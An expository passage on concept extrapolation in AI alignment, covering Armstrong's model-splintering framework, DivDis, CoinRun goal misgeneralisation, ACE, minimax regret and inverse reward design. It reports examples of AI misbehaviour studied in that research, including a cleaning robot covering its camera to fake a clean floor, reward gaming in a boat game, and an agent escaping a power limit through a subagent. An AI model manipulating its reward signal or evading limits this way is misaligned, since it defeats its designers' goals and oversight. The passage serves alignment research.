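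One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory explains them. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed, does this by maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate, as the cleaning robot did when it covered its camera.

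De Blanc would rather translate the goal. Suppose *U* gives the value of each state *x* in the old ontology, and φ(*x* | *y*) is the probability that the new state *y* corresponds to *x*. The new value of *y* is then an average of old values:

$$U_{\text{new}}(y)=\sum_{x}\varphi(x\mid y)\,U(x)$$

To find φ, he requires each model to be able to simulate the other. One can translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for predictions of sensor readings. A search program looks for the translations that minimize the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

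He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle square about equally between the two inner squares of the old model. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect.

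This was an easy case, since the sensors pick out the right-hand end in both models. Suppose the four squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the agent should get as far to the right as it can. De Blanc's translation would give the five squares values of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the two steps in the middle would be worth half as much as the steps at the ends. Equal steps of 0.75 seem just as reasonable, and so does a new top value of 4. The right choice depends on why anyone wanted the agent to go right, which can't be determined from the structure of the two corridors. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and hoped that others would improve on it.

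### Armstrong's definition of a model

Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a series of posts on the mathematics of changing models, compares one imperfect model with the next instead of comparing both with an ideal. An ideal reasoner like AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others. It does this after every observation, so nothing in the calculation shows when someone should re-examine the goal.

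He describes a model by three things:

$$M=\{F,\,E,\,Q\}$$

*F* is the set of features. *E* is the set of environments where the model applies, and each environment gives values to the features. *Q* is a probability distribution over the environments, so anyone who knows the values of some features can use it to predict others. For the ideal gas law, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are conditions like those in an ordinary room, and *Q* comes from the law.

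A second model *M*\* refines *M* if it covers every environment that *M* covers and performs at least as well there, as judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. *M*\* may describe those environments in more detail. A map *q* takes each detailed environment to its coarse version by dropping the extra features, so several detailed environments can map to the same coarse one.

Now let *R* be a reward function on the old model. A reward function *R*\* on the new model is what Armstrong calls a refactoring of *R* if it agrees with *R* wherever the old model applied:

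$$R^{*}(e^{*})=R(q(e^{*}))$$

Here *e*\* is any new environment that corresponds to an old one. For all other environments the equation allows *R*\* to take any value, so Armstrong considers only natural refactorings, which have a simple definition in terms of the new features. If exactly one natural refactoring exists, the reward carries over. If several exist and disagree, or none exists, the reward has splintered.

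### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, treats all gases alike (*R* in this equation is the gas constant, not a reward). The van der Waals equation refines it:

$$P=\frac{nRT}{V-nb}-\frac{an^{2}}{V^{2}}$$

The constant *b* is the volume that a mole of the molecules takes up, and *a* measures how strongly they attract each other. Both differ from gas to gas. In the old model, "one mole at 300 kelvin in 25 litres" is a single environment, but in the new model it is a separate environment for each gas, such as carbon dioxide or helium. The table gives the pressure of one mole at 300 kelvin, in atmospheres.

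| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals, carbon dioxide | Van der Waals, helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Half a litre | 49.2 | 39.5 | 51.6 |

The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give nearly the same pressure for carbon dioxide in 25 litres, but in half a litre the ideal gas law's result is about a quarter too high, judged by the van der Waals equation.

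Suppose engineers train a controller on 25-litre vessels and reward it for keeping the pressure low. The controller could have learned to reduce the pressure on the walls, *P*, or the calculated quantity *nRT*/*V*. The two are equal in the old model, and they differ by less than half a per cent in the training vessels. Both have simple definitions in the new model, but in a half-litre vessel of carbon dioxide *P* is 39 and *nRT*/*V* is 49. If the engineers were worried about the vessel bursting, they meant the pressure on the walls. If they were worried about how much gas a leak would release, *nRT*/*V* is the better successor, because at a fixed temperature it measures how tightly the gas is packed.

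The two rewards never agree exactly, even in 25 litres, so a usable definition needs a limit on how far they can differ. Armstrong admits that his definition is full of vague terms like "simply" and "approximately equal", and suggests measuring degrees of splintering instead of giving a yes or no.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

Adding features doesn't by itself splinter a reward. Armstrong shows this with a toy example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a factory sorts "rubes" from "bleggs". Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. A supervisor labels them by colour, while the AI that learns from the labels also sees shape, texture and glow. It might learn to add 1 point for a cube, half a point for smoothness and half a point for darkness, and to subtract 1 point for redness. A rube then scores 1 and a blegg scores 0, as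 the supervisor wants.

Getting the colour backwards does no harm as long as the features occur together. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it infers that the object is also a smooth, dark cube and classifies it correctly. The reward splinters when the features can vary separately. A smooth, dark, blue cube would score 2 points under the AI's rule, twice as much as a real rube, but 0 under the supervisor's rule.

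A sequence of small changes can hide an ambiguity in the goal. Suppose the AI first extends "count the red objects" to a world where colour and shape vary independently, using a model that contains only colour, so there is only one natural way to do it. It then adds shape to its model and continues counting red objects, which again seems the only natural choice. But comparing the final model directly with the training examples shows that "count the cubes" fits them equally well. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to check each new model against its original training situation, not just against its previous model.

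Without the word "natural", every reward would splinter all the time, because "count the red cubes except the next one" also fits all the evidence so far. Filan pressed this point in the AXRP interview. The record of Bitcoin transactions grows longer every day, so the world constantly enters states that nobody has seen before. Filan wants his bank balance to be high, and he asked what stops an AI from concluding that he will want it to be low once the record reaches a certain length.

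Armstrong agreed that splintering in this sense happens constantly. He would rule out the sudden reversal because it is complicated, because nothing else people value behaves that way, and because people would say they don't want their preferences to flip. He compared it to the problem of induction, the puzzle of why past regularities should continue, which scientists live with. When Filan asked how to program this, Armstrong could offer only a sketch in which the AI weighs such criteria against each other.

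An exception can also be correct. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, even though "sort everything except these two" looks as unnatural as "count every red cube but one". People accept the exception because they know what the display case is for.

### One successor, several or none

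Armstrong gives inertial mass as an example of a concept with only one real successor. Newton's physics defines it as force divided by acceleration, and relativity kept the idea in a changed form. He adds that physics may look tidier than it was because people have discarded the other candidates, and the history of mass supports him. According to relativity, an object moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light resists a sideways push as if its mass were multiplied by 1.25, and a push along its path as if its mass were multiplied by 1.95. Physicists had names for both quantities early in the twentieth century, but today they generally use "mass" for the rest mass, which does not change with speed.

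Even rest mass can splinter, depending on the question being asked. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two separate protons and two separate neutrons, so "total rest mass" could mean either the mass of the whole or the sum of the masses of its parts, which are equal in Newtonian physics. Armstrong's posts list this ambiguity as a case of splintering.

The original concept of temperature has at least two successors still in use. Physicists define temperature as the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy. The other successor is how hot or cold something feels, which depends on nerves as well as physics. On a winter morning, a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal draws heat out of the body faster. Someone keeping water pipes from freezing needs the physicist's concept, but someone looking after people on the bench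 needs to know how cold it feels to them.

Armstrong thinks some concepts have no successor. He gives the example of the ancient Greek elements, since nothing in modern physics plays the part that air and fire played in Greek physics. Filan objected that he still talks about air and fire and can recognise both. Armstrong answered that the old predictions about everyday events carry over (a rock thrown into a pond still sinks), but asked whether the gas around another planet would count as air.

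Political and moral concepts splinter too. In his slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could support Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without ranking them. When Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, supporters of both had to decide which they cared about more. The slides also list "Honour is vital" as a moral belief from the past. The word "honour" now covers reputation, personal integrity, chastity and revenge, and a machine ordered by Homer to increase people's honour would have to choose among them. Armstrong doesn't think Homer should simply have used modern concepts, because he expects ours, including happiness, to splinter as well.

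The same concept can be easy or hard to extend, depending partly on which cases happen to exist. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear gap between humans and other animals. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with abilities and values that only partly overlapped with ours, people would have found it much harder to say who has human rights.

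### Features that a goal cannot discard

Scientists can discard old concepts as well as refine them. They refined the concept of heat, but discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, because it didn't help them explain anything. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) argues that an AI can't freely discard the concepts its goals refer to. An AI with the goal "avoid human suffering" might be able to predict the world perfectly well without a feature called "suffering", but if it drops the feature, it loses the goal. It has to work out what suffering is in terms of its new model.

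Armstrong therefore distinguishes two skills. Empirical generalisation means updating features after the model changes, so that the agent can still influence the world effectively. Value generalisation means extending the goal as well. An agent that explores a boat-racing video game may discover that it collects the most points by going round in circles forever. This discovery improves its model of the game but gives it no reason to think the designers wanted the boat to finish the race. Armstrong adds that unlimited observation and computing power would eventually answer every empirical question, but extending a goal involves moral choices that observations alone cannot settle.

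The contrast is a little too sharp, since some goals contain features that their owners ought to drop. A doctor in 1800 might have wanted to strengthen his patients' vital force. When vitalism failed, he did not need a modern equivalent, because he had cared about the force only as a way to make his patients well. Armstrong similarly thinks an AI should find out what Filan wants the money in his bank account for, and can treat the rest as a question of fact. An agent must keep whatever people value for its own sake, but it can identify those things only if it already understands their goals fairly well.

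Armstrong also thinks research on value generalisation will make AI systems more capable, because an AI that can extend human goals to new situations will also have learned to update its model of the world. He doubts that better empirical generalisation would help much with values, since an AI can know what people would want and still pursue something else. That is a good argument about motives, but in 2022 he was more hopeful about understanding. He argued that an AI with a good model of the world, trained on videos of happy people, should not find it hard to consider that the goal might be real happy people instead of more videos. So a better model would at least make it easier for an AI to think of the right successor.

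### New situations and new models

Armstrong's posts connect splintering with going out of distribution, which means meeting cases unlike the training data. A commenter thought this connection was weak. A classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs may sort animals by colour and then fail on a white cat, even though its features and probabilities have not changed. The commenter preferred to treat splintering as a change that a learning system makes to its own features. In most neural networks, the set of features never formally changes, because training only adjusts numbers inside a fixed structure.

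The description of a situation can also change while the situation stays familiar. De Blanc's agent got a new description of its corridor without leaving it, and a physicist can learn quantum mechanics without leaving the room.

Armstrong asked why the difference mattered if the same remedies might work for both. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. Designers can keep a system away from unfamiliar cases by controlling its environment or teaching it to detect such cases, but to keep its goal stable while it learns, they have to restrict how its features can change. The commenter agreed that the options are much the same once either problem has occurred. By 2022 Armstrong was describing a continuum, with a car in a new colour at one end and a new theory of physics at the other.

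Another commenter asked what the term adds to ideas machine learning researchers already use, such as underspecification, where many predictors fit the training data equally well. It adds very little for the cubes and eggs, but more in cases like the quantum agent's, where the old goal is stated in terms of atoms and the new model has none. The agent then cannot write down the competing predictors until somebody relates the two sets of features.

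Armstrong's framework is general enough to describe cars and quantum physics in the same terms, but this generality is also a weakness. Later posts in his series rebuild the theory using category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the maps between them, so that he can compare any two models and measure how well they correspond. In the AXRP interview, he said that he had wanted to be sure such a framework existed, and that he did not know whether it was useful except as an aid to thinking. He also conceded that it is so general that one can easily construct toy worlds where extending a concept works, and others where it fails.

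A concept has a right extension to new situations if its everyday versions are approximations to a single exact concept. Armstrong thinks that most of physics turned out to be like this. But if there are too many possible extensions, and a wrong choice has bad enough results, no method could choose safely. Human values do not come from a single exact formula, so they do not fit the first case. Armstrong still believes that people can extend their values safely to extreme situations, but he thinks we will learn how hard this is more from experiment than from theory.

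## Generating candidate meanings and choosing among them

Researchers who have tried to build concept extrapolation divide the work into two stages. First, a system produces several meanings that all fit the cases people have labelled. Then it picks one, perhaps after asking somebody, or finds a course of action acceptable under all of them. An ordinary learning system settles on one meaning without indicating that others also fit. For the cleaning robot, "the floor is clean" and "the picture shows no dirt" both fit every test its designers ran with the lens uncovered. A robot with both candidates can ask which one its designers meant, or it can satisfy both by sweeping the floor and leaving the lens alone.

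In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that people pay too much attention to choosing between candidate meanings. He thinks that if an AI hesitates between making videos of happy humans and making actual humans happy, most of the problem is already solved, because somebody can tell it the answer or it can act cautiously. He considers it harder to get the AI to include the right meaning among its candidates at all.

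### Several answers from one network

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that produces such a list for image and text classifiers. In its running example, every cow in a set of labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can get all the labels right by using either the animal or the background. Neural networks tend to use whichever feature is easier to learn. Training several networks separately does not help much, because they tend to learn the same feature.

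DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads, and each head makes its own prediction. Training pushes every head to get the labelled photographs right. At the same time, the network sees unlabelled photographs from the new setting, including some cows on sand, and training penalises any two heads whose predictions there carry information about each other. The penalty is the mutual information between the predictions *a* and *b*:

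$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled photographs for which one head predicts *a* and the other predicts *b*, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares for each head separately.

Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain cows and camels on grass and sand in equal numbers. If one head tracks the animal and the other tracks the background, their mutual information is zero, because the animal doesn't predict the background. If both heads track the animal, their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. It is the same if one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, since both still depend on the same feature. This is why Lee and colleagues penalise shared information instead of agreement.

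A head could also avoid the penalty by giving every unlabelled photograph the same label. An extra term discourages this by keeping the share of each label close to a figure the designers supply.

To choose a head, the method finds the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most and asks a person to label them. It then keeps the head with the most correct answers. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, but one label for a cow on sand can be enough. They also prove how many labels are sufficient if the photographs are picked at random:

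$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^{2}}$$

*N* is the number of heads, Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best, and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. With a difference of 30 percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, choosing between two heads takes 98 labels and choosing among a thousand takes 236. This supports Armstrong's view that choosing is the easier stage, as long as a person can label the deciding cases.

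### Birds, faces and tumours

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on data in which a misleading feature perfectly predicted the label. In one task, the classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but every labelled waterbird appeared in front of water and every labelled landbird in front of land. Two tasks used photographs of faces. In a language task, the classifier had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the misleading feature was the presence of words such as "never". The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on the combination of label and misleading feature it handled worst.

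| Task | Guessing | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 50 | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth open or closed (misleading feature: lipstick) | 50 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive or not (misleading feature: smiling) | 50 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Relation between two sentences | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 71.5 |

The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they did not use unlabelled data from the new setting, and Lee and colleagues expected them to fail. A better comparison on the bird task is a pair of separately trained networks, where the researchers used the same kind of labels to choose the better one. The chosen network reached 36.0 per cent, so most of the improvement came from making the heads differ.

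DivDis also did well when the differences in the new setting arose naturally. It classified tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no labelled data with 90.4 per cent accuracy, against 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. It had less effect on chest X-rays, where many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised a standard measure of accuracy from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

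DivDis had its weakest result on the original version of the face data, where a few labelled examples break the pattern. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. An earlier method achieved 81.1 per cent when its designers could use labels for the misleading feature to adjust its settings, and 40.6 per cent without those labels. One possible reason for DivDis's low score is that its penalty is lowest when the heads' predictions are independent. If 90 per cent of the unlabelled photographs showed cows on grass or camels on sand, correct animal and background heads would still share about 0.37 nats of information, so training would push them towards some other pair of rules.

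The designers also have to choose the number of heads. In another test, each picture combined four small images, any of which predicted the label. With four heads, the highest accuracy any head reached on each image was 99.4, 75.1, 66.1 and 53.4 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so no head had learned much about the fourth image, although a network trained directly on it reached 68.7 per cent. If the intended meaning had depended on that image, a person choosing among the heads would have had no good option.

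Large modern image models are trained on pictures of animals and birds in so many places that they might do well on some of these tests without DivDis. Armstrong does not count this as generalisation, because the extra training data already covers such unusual cases.

### How unlabelled data divide a concept

The number of possible meanings depends partly on the unlabelled data the system sees after the labelled examples. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled set, both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so a classifier could use any of hundreds of features.

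If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, a system has reason to treat the two digits as separate features. If they instead include digits made from the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, the halves become the useful features, even though the labels are the same in both cases. Armstrong said he had not thought of the problem this way until his team worked on image classification.

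The same applies to the cubes and eggs in the factory. A system that never sees a blue cube, and has no model of the world that includes one, has no reason to separate colour from shape. So someone or something has to supply relevant examples of an extreme situation before anyone can ask what the concept means there. The examples don't need labels, which makes them easier to obtain, but they still have to exist or be easy to imagine.

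### Agents that ran past the coin

Ambiguous labels cause more trouble when a system acts on what it has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

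They found the same pattern in mazes. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

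In one maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training rewards gave no information about that.

When just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Adding this variety takes little effort if designers know that the coin might move, but it doesn't help with differences they haven't thought of.

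### Two candidate rewards for CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it any rewards in the new levels. They used the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, though most of the team worked outside the company.

The researchers first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. They also used a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves. The ACE agent started with the same kind of training levels, where it learned which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to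 reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other version, a person looked at a high-scoring picture for each candidate and picked the one that showed success, which gave the agent one bit of information. This agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

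| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Average of two candidate rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| One bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Averaging the candidates gave half of the improvement over the standard agent without any human help. The recordings also suggest that the goal had changed. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall even though the coin was behind the agent, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, monsters stood behind the coin. The standard agent got stuck on the left, but the ACE agent went straight to the coin because the monsters no longer mattered once it had the reward.

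With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels shifts the results by only a few tenths of a percentage point, but Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs. ACE is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot tell from the paper how it found the two candidates or how much its ability to find them depended on the game. Two candidates were enough because CoinRun had one misleading feature, and the human could choose between them by looking at two pictures.

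The score also differs from the one in the original study. Langosco and colleagues separated levels in which the agent died or got stuck from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end. They also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues counted only whether the agent got the coin, and compared the result with the baseline that moves right. They report that one of the original researchers considered this scoring reasonable. However, the best agent failed in 28.30 per cent of levels, and the score does not show how many of those failures, if any, were due to lava and monsters instead of a wrong goal. The paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is a large claim to base on one game, though the conclusion calls the work a first step.

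### Training where a wrong goal costs most

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective. The usual objective is the average reward over all training levels. The paper proposes minimizing the worst expected regret, where regret is the difference between what the best policy would earn in a level and what the agent earns.

Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one training level out of a thousand, and getting it is worth 1. An agent that always runs right, and so misses the coin in that level, loses only 0.001 on average. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average would accept this agent. But the agent's regret in the unusual level is 1, so a process that minimises worst-case regret would reject it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the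 average, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret.

In gridworld experiments, agents trained on randomly generated levels pursued the wrong goal. Methods that concentrate training on levels with high regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. The result helps explain why a few randomly placed coins were so useful to Langosco and colleagues, and it offers a way to use even rarer ones. Unlike ACE, these methods need a correct reward in the unusual levels. A designer who can generate a level with a displaced coin can easily supply that reward. This is much harder for a concept such as power, because designers may be unable to generate the unusual cases or score them.

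### A cautious mix of candidates

An AI that cannot ask anyone which meaning was intended may still be able to act well under several candidates. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Suppose an AI has a budget of 10,000. Making a human happy costs 100, and making a video of a happy human costs 1. One candidate, *R*₁, counts happy humans, and the other, *R*₂, counts videos.

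If the AI maximises *R*₁ + *R*₂, it buys 10,000 videos and makes nobody happy, because a video adds as much to the sum as a happy human and costs a hundredth as much. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms instead, it has to solve

$$\max_{h}\ \left[\log h+\log(10{,}000-100h)\right]$$

where *h* is the number of happy humans. At the maximum, 1/*h* = 100/(10,000 − 100*h*), so *h* is 50. The AI spends half its budget on 50 happy humans and the other half on 5,000 videos. Had it known that people wanted happy humans, it could have afforded 100, so the uncertainty costs half of the possible benefit.

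The logarithm works because each further unit adds less than the one before. Armstrong thinks human preferences behave similarly. Few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but acting on most of their answers would leave a world with both art and people in it. With logarithms, the choice of units also doesn't affect the outcome. If the AI counts videos in thousands, the plain sum favours happy humans, but the sum of logarithms still leads to 50 happy humans and 5,000 videos.

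This arrangement gives no protection if the intended meaning is missing from the list. Suppose the candidates are videos of happy humans and photographs of happy humans, each at a cost of 1. The AI follows the cautious rule exactly, buys 5,000 of each and makes nobody happy. Nothing in the calculation shows that a better candidate was missing. Too many bad candidates also cause problems, even when the right one is on the list. If there are 99 bad candidates and the right one, all with the same form and equal weights, each gets a hundredth of the budget, which is enough for only one happy human.

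Candidates can also contradict each other. Filan applied his bank balance example to the mix, with one candidate that rates higher balances as better and another that rates lower ones as better. If the balance can be anywhere between 0 and 100, the sum of the logarithms is highest at 50, which is not the best balance under either candidate. Armstrong agreed that the method does not work for directly opposed values, such as human flourishing and extreme suffering, and called it a placeholder. By contrast, an AI can combine flourishing with a goal like making paperclips, since it can produce some of both. For strange reversals, he hoped that a candidate that suddenly gives something negative value would be cancelled out by one that suddenly doubles its value. That still requires some way of weighting the candidates.

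### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer has written as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The paper compares this to conversation. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually infer that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

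In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward function has no sensible value for it. A robot that follows the function literally may drive into lava. But none of the training maps contained lava, so a reward function that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on them. The robot therefore has no reason to believe Alice is indifferent to lava.

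Their model assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. With *w̃* for the weights in the stated reward and *w*\* for those in the intended one,

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*})\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*}\cdot\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here ξ is a route that the robot would take in the training environment if it followed *w̃*, and φ(ξ) records features of the route, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. A larger β means a more reliable designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible *w*\* given *w̃*. Since no training route crosses lava, the calculation doesn't change the robot's initial uncertainty about lava.

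The robot also has to account for this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the short route has four steps, one of them across lava, and the detour has eight. The lava square could add −10, 0 or 10 to the total, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route, for an expected total of −4. A robot that plans for the worst case gives the short route a total of −14 and takes the detour, which totals −8.

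Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally, even when the sensors supplied 50 numbers for each square and none of them identified lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into the familiar types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because the routes it reasoned from depended on the classifier's output instead of directly on the sensor readings. It had to find weights that explained those routes and estimate how uncertain the weights were.

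Planning for the worst case, unlike maximising the sum of logarithms, depends on how the robot measures each candidate. In the example of humans and videos, an AI that maximises the smaller of the two counts chooses 99 of each. If it counts videos in thousands, it makes only about 9 humans happy. The result also depends on where each measure has its zero, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a reference for comparing rewards. In their tests, the average features of the training routes worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary.

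Their method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. They point out that the robot would stay away from an unfamiliar giant pot of gold just as it stays away from lava. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

Inverse reward design can recover only a reward function that was among its initial candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidate intended rewards can differ from the rewards a designer could write down, so a simple formula can be evidence for a more complicated goal. But someone still has to specify the candidates and their initial probabilities. Armstrong considers this a bit of a cheat in Bayesian methods, because he thinks finding good candidates is most of the problem. DivDis searches for candidates, but only among rules that its network can learn and its unlabelled data can distinguish.

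### When a person cannot see the question

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about systems that generate several hypotheses and detect conflicts among them. He was less sure what a powerful future AI should do after detecting a conflict. An image classifier can show a person some pictures, but a powerful AI's conflict might be between two complicated, abstract concepts in its model of the world, and nobody might know how to write code that explains the difference to a person.

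Byrnes considered using the AI's own intelligence to work out how to ask a person about an ambiguous case. The AI would need to be motivated to find out what the person really wants, so the designers would be relying on the same motivation that the question was supposed to check.

Armstrong sees asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He expects advanced systems to use other methods, such as an idealised version of human feedback, people's preferences about how their values should develop, or a cautious mix. These would reduce the number of questions, but each would first have to be defined or learned. An idealised version of human feedback is also an extended concept, so an AI could get it wrong in the same way.

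An AI could also ask a person about consequences. The person who helped the ACE agent didn't need to understand either reward function, because two pictures showed what each would count as success. For an abstract conflict, the AI could describe two plans that the candidate meanings rank differently and ask which is better. This seems to be the most practical reply to Byrnes, but it works only if the descriptions include everything that matters. Robot A in the corridor could truthfully report that it will stand still for the rest of the task. A person who reads only that would approve the plan without learning about the helper that can teleport.

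One commenter on Armstrong's CoinRun work was more hopeful, arguing that an AI that can do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence and find an experiment to tell them apart, possibly by asking a person. The commenter thought an AI without this ability would usually be too weak to be very dangerous. A dangerous AI may have this ability, but it might not use it to check its own goals, just as Langosco and colleagues' agents were skilled at the game and still ran past the coin.

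### Extending the concept of power

To extend "power" to the case of the subagent, an AI would first need at least two candidate meanings. Power could mean what A itself can achieve, which attainable utility preservation measures, or what A or anything working for it can achieve. In the corridor with teleporters, only the second measure rises when the subagent becomes able to teleport, and one bit of feedback would be enough to choose it. Without feedback, A could use whichever measure gives the larger penalty.

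Generating the second candidate is harder. The agents in the attainable utility preservation experiments could not build other agents, so the two measures would have agreed on every example from those worlds. Somebody would have to add examples with subagents, or the AI would have to imagine them from its own model of the world. An AI using inverse reward design can treat the formula as evidence from worlds without subagents, and conclude that the formula doesn't settle how to count subagents' power. But the AI would still need a broader definition of power among the candidates it starts with.

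The features are also harder to find than a coin or a lava square. A coin is visible in a single picture, but a robot's power depends on what it could do in situations that may never arise. The broader candidate also needs to recognise what is working on A's behalf, and Armstrong's boulder shows how difficult that is. A very broad candidate could count the abilities of everyone A has ever helped. If A always followed the measure with the largest penalty, it might then refuse to teach a child arithmetic.

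The chosen candidate is still a learned proxy with its own errors. If A optimises against it, A may find cases nobody considered, such as persuading a person to act on its behalf without giving an order. The system would therefore have to keep looking for new candidates as its options grow. In the CoinRun experiment, the chosen reward had to withstand only 100,000 steps of training in a game with a few kinds of object.

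These experiments deal with birds, faces, coins and types of ground rather than a concept like power, and in nearly all of them a person can see the right answer in a picture. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a system learns "power" from ordinary cases and then recognises a subagent as a breach of a limit on power. Armstrong's corridor would be small enough for a first attempt.

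## Whether every safety method needs concept extrapolation

Extending a concept like power is hard enough that designers might prefer a safety method that doesn't require it. They could seal an AI in a room and only let it answer questions, or give it no reason to resist when people switch it off. Armstrong spent years working on such methods. In his 2022 interview with AXRP, he already saw concept extrapolation as the centre of AI alignment, which is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In August 2026, he argued that nobody can solve alignment without concept extrapolation, which he now called value generalisation.

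### Armstrong's premises

His argument rests mainly on four claims, which he labels with letters:

- B: human values have no formal definition that holds across all possible futures.
- C: most alignment failures are failures to extend a concept.
- D: an AI that optimises is drawn to the cases where definitions are weakest.
- E: nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems that avoid extending concepts.

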